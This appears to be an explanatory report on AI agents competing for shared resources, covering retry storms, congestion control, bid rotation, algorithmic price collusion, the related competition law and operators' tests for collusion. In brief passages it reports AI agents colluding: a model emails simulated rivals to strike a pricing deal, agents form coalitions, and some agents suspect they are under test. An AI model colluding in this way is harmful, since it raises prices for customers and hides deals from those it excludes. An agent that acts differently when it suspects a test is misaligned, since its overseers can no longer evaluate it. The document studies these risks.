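Suppose a server can do 100 units of work per second. Answering a request takes one unit and rejecting it takes a tenth of a unit. After a brief fault, 1,000 programs all retry exactly one second later. Rejecting 1,000 requests takes all 100 units, so the server can't answer any of them. If the programs keep retrying together every second, the outage continues long after the fault has gone. The server could have answered all 1,000 requests if they had arrived evenly over ten seconds.

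Programmers usually deal with this through exponential backoff, in which a program doubles its waiting time after every failure. Doubling alone isn't enough in this example, because programs that fail together also retry together. Each program also has to retry at a random moment within its waiting period. The table shows the result, assuming for simplicity that each round of retries ends before the next one starts.

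| Waiting period | Programs still trying | Requests per second | Answered in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 1,000 | 500 | 111 |
| 0 to 4 seconds | 889 | 222 | 346 |
| 0 to 8 seconds | 543 | 68 | 543 |

The server clears the backlog within 14 seconds, but a program can do better by ignoring the rule. In the first round, which lasts two seconds, each request has an 11% chance of an answer, so a program that sends ten requests a second has about a 90% chance of getting at least one. If every program did this, the server would spend all its time rejecting requests and no program would get an answer.

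Coding agents often repeat themselves. In 85% of Zheng and colleagues' runs with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. These repeats loaded the agent's own workspace, not a shared API, but Anthropic's job-queue experiment shows that persistence can also flood a shared queue with requests.

An API operator can limit each account's requests and discard the excess before it uses much capacity. It can also give each program a different time to retry. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, giving identical agents different numbers was enough to spread them across two servers. Different retry times might spread out requests in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this.

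### Lessons from internet congestion

The early internet had a similar problem. In October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders had kept resending lost data into a network that was already full. In 1988 Van Jacobson described a remedy in which each sender raised its rate gradually and cut it sharply when data was lost.

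Senders can equalise their shares of a line without communicating if they all halve their rates when it overflows and otherwise raise them by equal amounts. Suppose a line carries 100 units per second, and one sender uses 80 while another uses 20. When the line overflows, they drop to 40 and 10, then add equal amounts until it is full again, at 65 and 35. After the next overflow they drop again and climb back to 57.5 and 42.5, so the gap halves each time. Companies that have never dealt with each other can write programs that share a line this way, as long as they all follow the same published rule. This is a useful precedent for agents trained separately by different developers.

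The rule also rewards cheating. If one sender cuts its rate by only an eighth while the other halves its own, they settle at 80 and 20 in the cheat's favour. In 2002, Aditya Akella and colleagues modelled selfish senders and found that selfishness did little harm with an older version of the protocol but could make the network very inefficient with newer ones, unless the network penalised senders that took too much. Most senders comply because the rule is part of their operating system, but an agent that writes its own code can more easily break it.

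A penalty works best when it falls on the agent that causes the problem. Huang and colleagues' server cut everyone's allocation when total requests were too high, so an agent that asked for more than its share still benefited. The server could instead have met the smallest requests first and given what remained to the agent with the largest request. With a capacity of 20 and four requests for 4, a fifth agent would get 4 even if it asked for 8. Network engineers call this max-min fairness. Huang and colleagues did not test it, so it is unclear whether their agents would have lowered their requests.

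### Auction rules and bid rotation

Some auction rules make it easier for bidders to keep prices low by taking turns winning. Suppose an item is worth 10 to each of two bidders, and it is the first bidder's turn to win. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so if the first bidder bids 10 and the second bids 0, the first pays nothing. The second bidder can't profit by breaking the pattern, because it would have to bid more than 10 to win and would then pay 10. If winners pay their own bids instead, the first bidder has to bid low to get a bargain, so the second can outbid it and profit.

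If the auctions continue, future turns can outweigh that gain. Suppose n bidders rotate, and one that wins out of turn triggers a return to full competition with no profit for anyone. A bidder that has just had its turn is the most tempted, because it has the longest wait. With δ as the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, the rotation holds if

δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1

This requires δ to be at least 0.62 with two bidders and 0.86 with five. More bidders and less frequent auctions therefore make rotation harder. For machine slots sold minutes apart, though, δ is so close to 1 that these changes would have little effect. A minimum price reduces what the bidders gain from rotating but does not change the threshold.

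Sealed bids offer limited protection against rotation, because a bidder that loses on its own turn knows at once that somebody cheated, even if the auctioneer publishes nothing. Secrecy can only hide which of several others did it. Bidders can also find ways to communicate. In American auctions of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, some used the last digits of their bids to tell a rival which licence to leave alone. The regulator later restricted bids to preset amounts.

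An operator could also keep changing which agents compete with each other. In a study by Eschenbaum and colleagues, sellers whose strategies were fixed after training stopped colluding when they met new opponents, but sellers that keep learning may collude again. Regrouping is easier for a company that assigns agents to machines than for a marketplace whose sellers choose where to trade.

### Does hiding information help?

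The evidence is mixed on whether limiting what sellers know about each other helps prevent collusion. Hiding rivals' remaining seats barely reduced collusion in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, and landlords may even compete harder when they can see one another's vacancies. Sellers can also learn to keep prices high from past prices alone, which any shop has to show its customers. The evidence on rents suggests a stronger case for restricting information that competitors pool in a single program, and the authorities have concentrated on such cases.

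### Why does tacit collusion escape competition law?

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements rather than high prices. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but it allows each company to adapt to what its rivals do. British law uses much the same test.

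A court can order companies to stop meeting or exchanging data, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment do what the law allows, since each responds to public prices and pursues its own profit without any agreement.

A company is in a weaker legal position if its agents make deals in writing. Claude Opus 4.6's emails to its simulated competitors, for example, left a record of an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, so the company can't avoid liability by blaming its software.

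### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "common pricing algorithms". *Business and Professions Code section 16729* (Public.Law) defines these as any method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Commercial terms include availability and output, so the definition also covers a shared program that advises companies to hold back supply.

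Using or distributing such an algorithm is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another to adopt its recommendations. The law firm analysis *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. Another firm's analysis, *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* (Paul, Weiss), notes that the law does not affect companies with their own pricing tools. Two shops that gave the same language model each other's public prices might fit the definition, but they would not break the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

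The more important change may be procedural. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to fuel companies, quotes the new rule that a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Federal courts generally require such facts, according to Morgan Lewis. The rule makes it easier to start a case over algorithmic pricing, but the buyer still has to prove an agreement.

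The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025) covers only residential rents. It prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete, including through software with a "coordinating function". Such software collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from landlords under separate ownership. The law also bars landlords from setting rents based on the software's recommendations.

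On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that last provision in a case brought by RealPage, the rent-software company. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the court treated the recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably restricts that speech too much. The court called its decision a "close call", and the state has since asked it to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. If the reasoning stands, other laws that restrict pricing recommendations could face the same objection.

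RealPage has also accepted limits on its software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists the terms the two sides proposed in November 2025. The software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between users, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to the Charlotte television station WSOC-TV.

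A court refused to throw out another lawsuit, brought by a coalition of states, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). In a separate case, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and the companies they had sued (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). These settlements don't establish whether the software broke the law.

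The terms of the RealPage settlement fit the evidence on rents fairly well. A ban on nonpublic data would not be enough on its own, because one program could use public data to recommend high rents to all its users. The requirement to redesign features that align prices addresses that risk more directly. But neither the settlement nor the two state laws would stop separate algorithms from learning to keep prices high without an agreement.

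### Testing agents by making one deviate

An operator could copy its agents, including their memories, into a simulated market, force one to cut its price, and see whether the others retaliate, as researchers do. The reaction to a single cut can be misleading, so the operator should also force a price rise and search for the most profitable policy against the others. If the agents take turns on a machine, the operator could run the same test by making one agent bid out of turn.

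A marketplace usually can't copy its sellers' software. It could open a test shop that sometimes undercuts its sellers, but this would affect real prices and show only how those sellers react to a newcomer. Such tests also have limited legal value because they can show that a program punishes price cuts, but not that its owner agreed to anything with a competitor. California's law does not require companies to run them.

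*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes building supervision into markets where AI agents negotiate copyright licences. The supervision would combine legal rules, technical protocols and an institution that oversees both. The proposal covers collusion, conflict and failures to coordinate, but it is untested.

### What the remedies can cost

Agents often need the same abilities to share a resource sensibly as to collude. Without memory, Kumar and colleagues' agents stopped forming coalitions but also stopped trading favours. Stopping agents from communicating is risky too, since agents that could communicate overused the resource less in Piatti and colleagues' simulations and collided less often in Hansen and colleagues' competitive runs.

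An operator should ask whom the coordination harms, because a rule against all coordination would treat harmless and harmful cases alike. When one company's agents take turns on its own machine, fewer requests collide and usually nobody outside the company is worse off, but customers pay more when competing sellers take turns winning contracts.

Where turn-taking is useful, the operator can build a rotation into the system. Agents then have less reason to bargain over their places, and the rotation works even if they can't remember earlier rounds. The operator could also replace private messages with a public log, so that agents can still warn each other about deadlines but can't easily hide a deal from those it excludes. There is little evidence yet for either change.

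### How to run an abundance control

Before restricting agents, an operator can check whether the shortage causes the problem. Suppose five agents share one machine and some of them have started to make deals.

1. Find out how many machines the agents would use at once if there were no charge and no queue. If the answer is five, then five machines remove the shortage.
2. Assign groups of agents at random to one machine or to five. Keep the prompts, memory, messages, credits and votes the same.
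3. Record the same things in both conditions, including deals, missed deadlines, finished work and how often each agent goes without.
4. Give some groups two, three or four machines. As in Johnson's experiment, behaviour may change at an intermediate level of scarcity, which a comparison of the two extremes would miss.
5. Move some groups from shortage to plenty and others the opposite way, without erasing their memories. As with Hamon and colleagues' farming agents, habits can outlast the shortage that created them.

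If the deals appear only with one machine, adding capacity may solve the problem. If they appear equally often with five machines, the operator should look at the prompts, messages and models instead. If they persist only in groups that started with a shortage, clearing the agents' memories after adding capacity may help.

GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of Kumar and colleagues' rounds. An operator running the test would need about 135 independent rounds in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Rounds in the same run are not independent, because one deal can last for many of them, so the real number is higher.

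API operators can run the same test by raising the request limit for a random set of accounts. Marketplace operators can vary the sellers' stock in a simulation, but they have to compare prices with the competitive level at each amount of stock, because scarcity can raise prices even without collusion. In all three settings, agents may notice a sudden change and suspect a test, as some of Kumar and colleagues' agents did when they had run out of time. Operators can make a less conspicuous comparison by using ordinary changes in capacity, such as quiet nights or newly installed machines, but other conditions may change at the same time.
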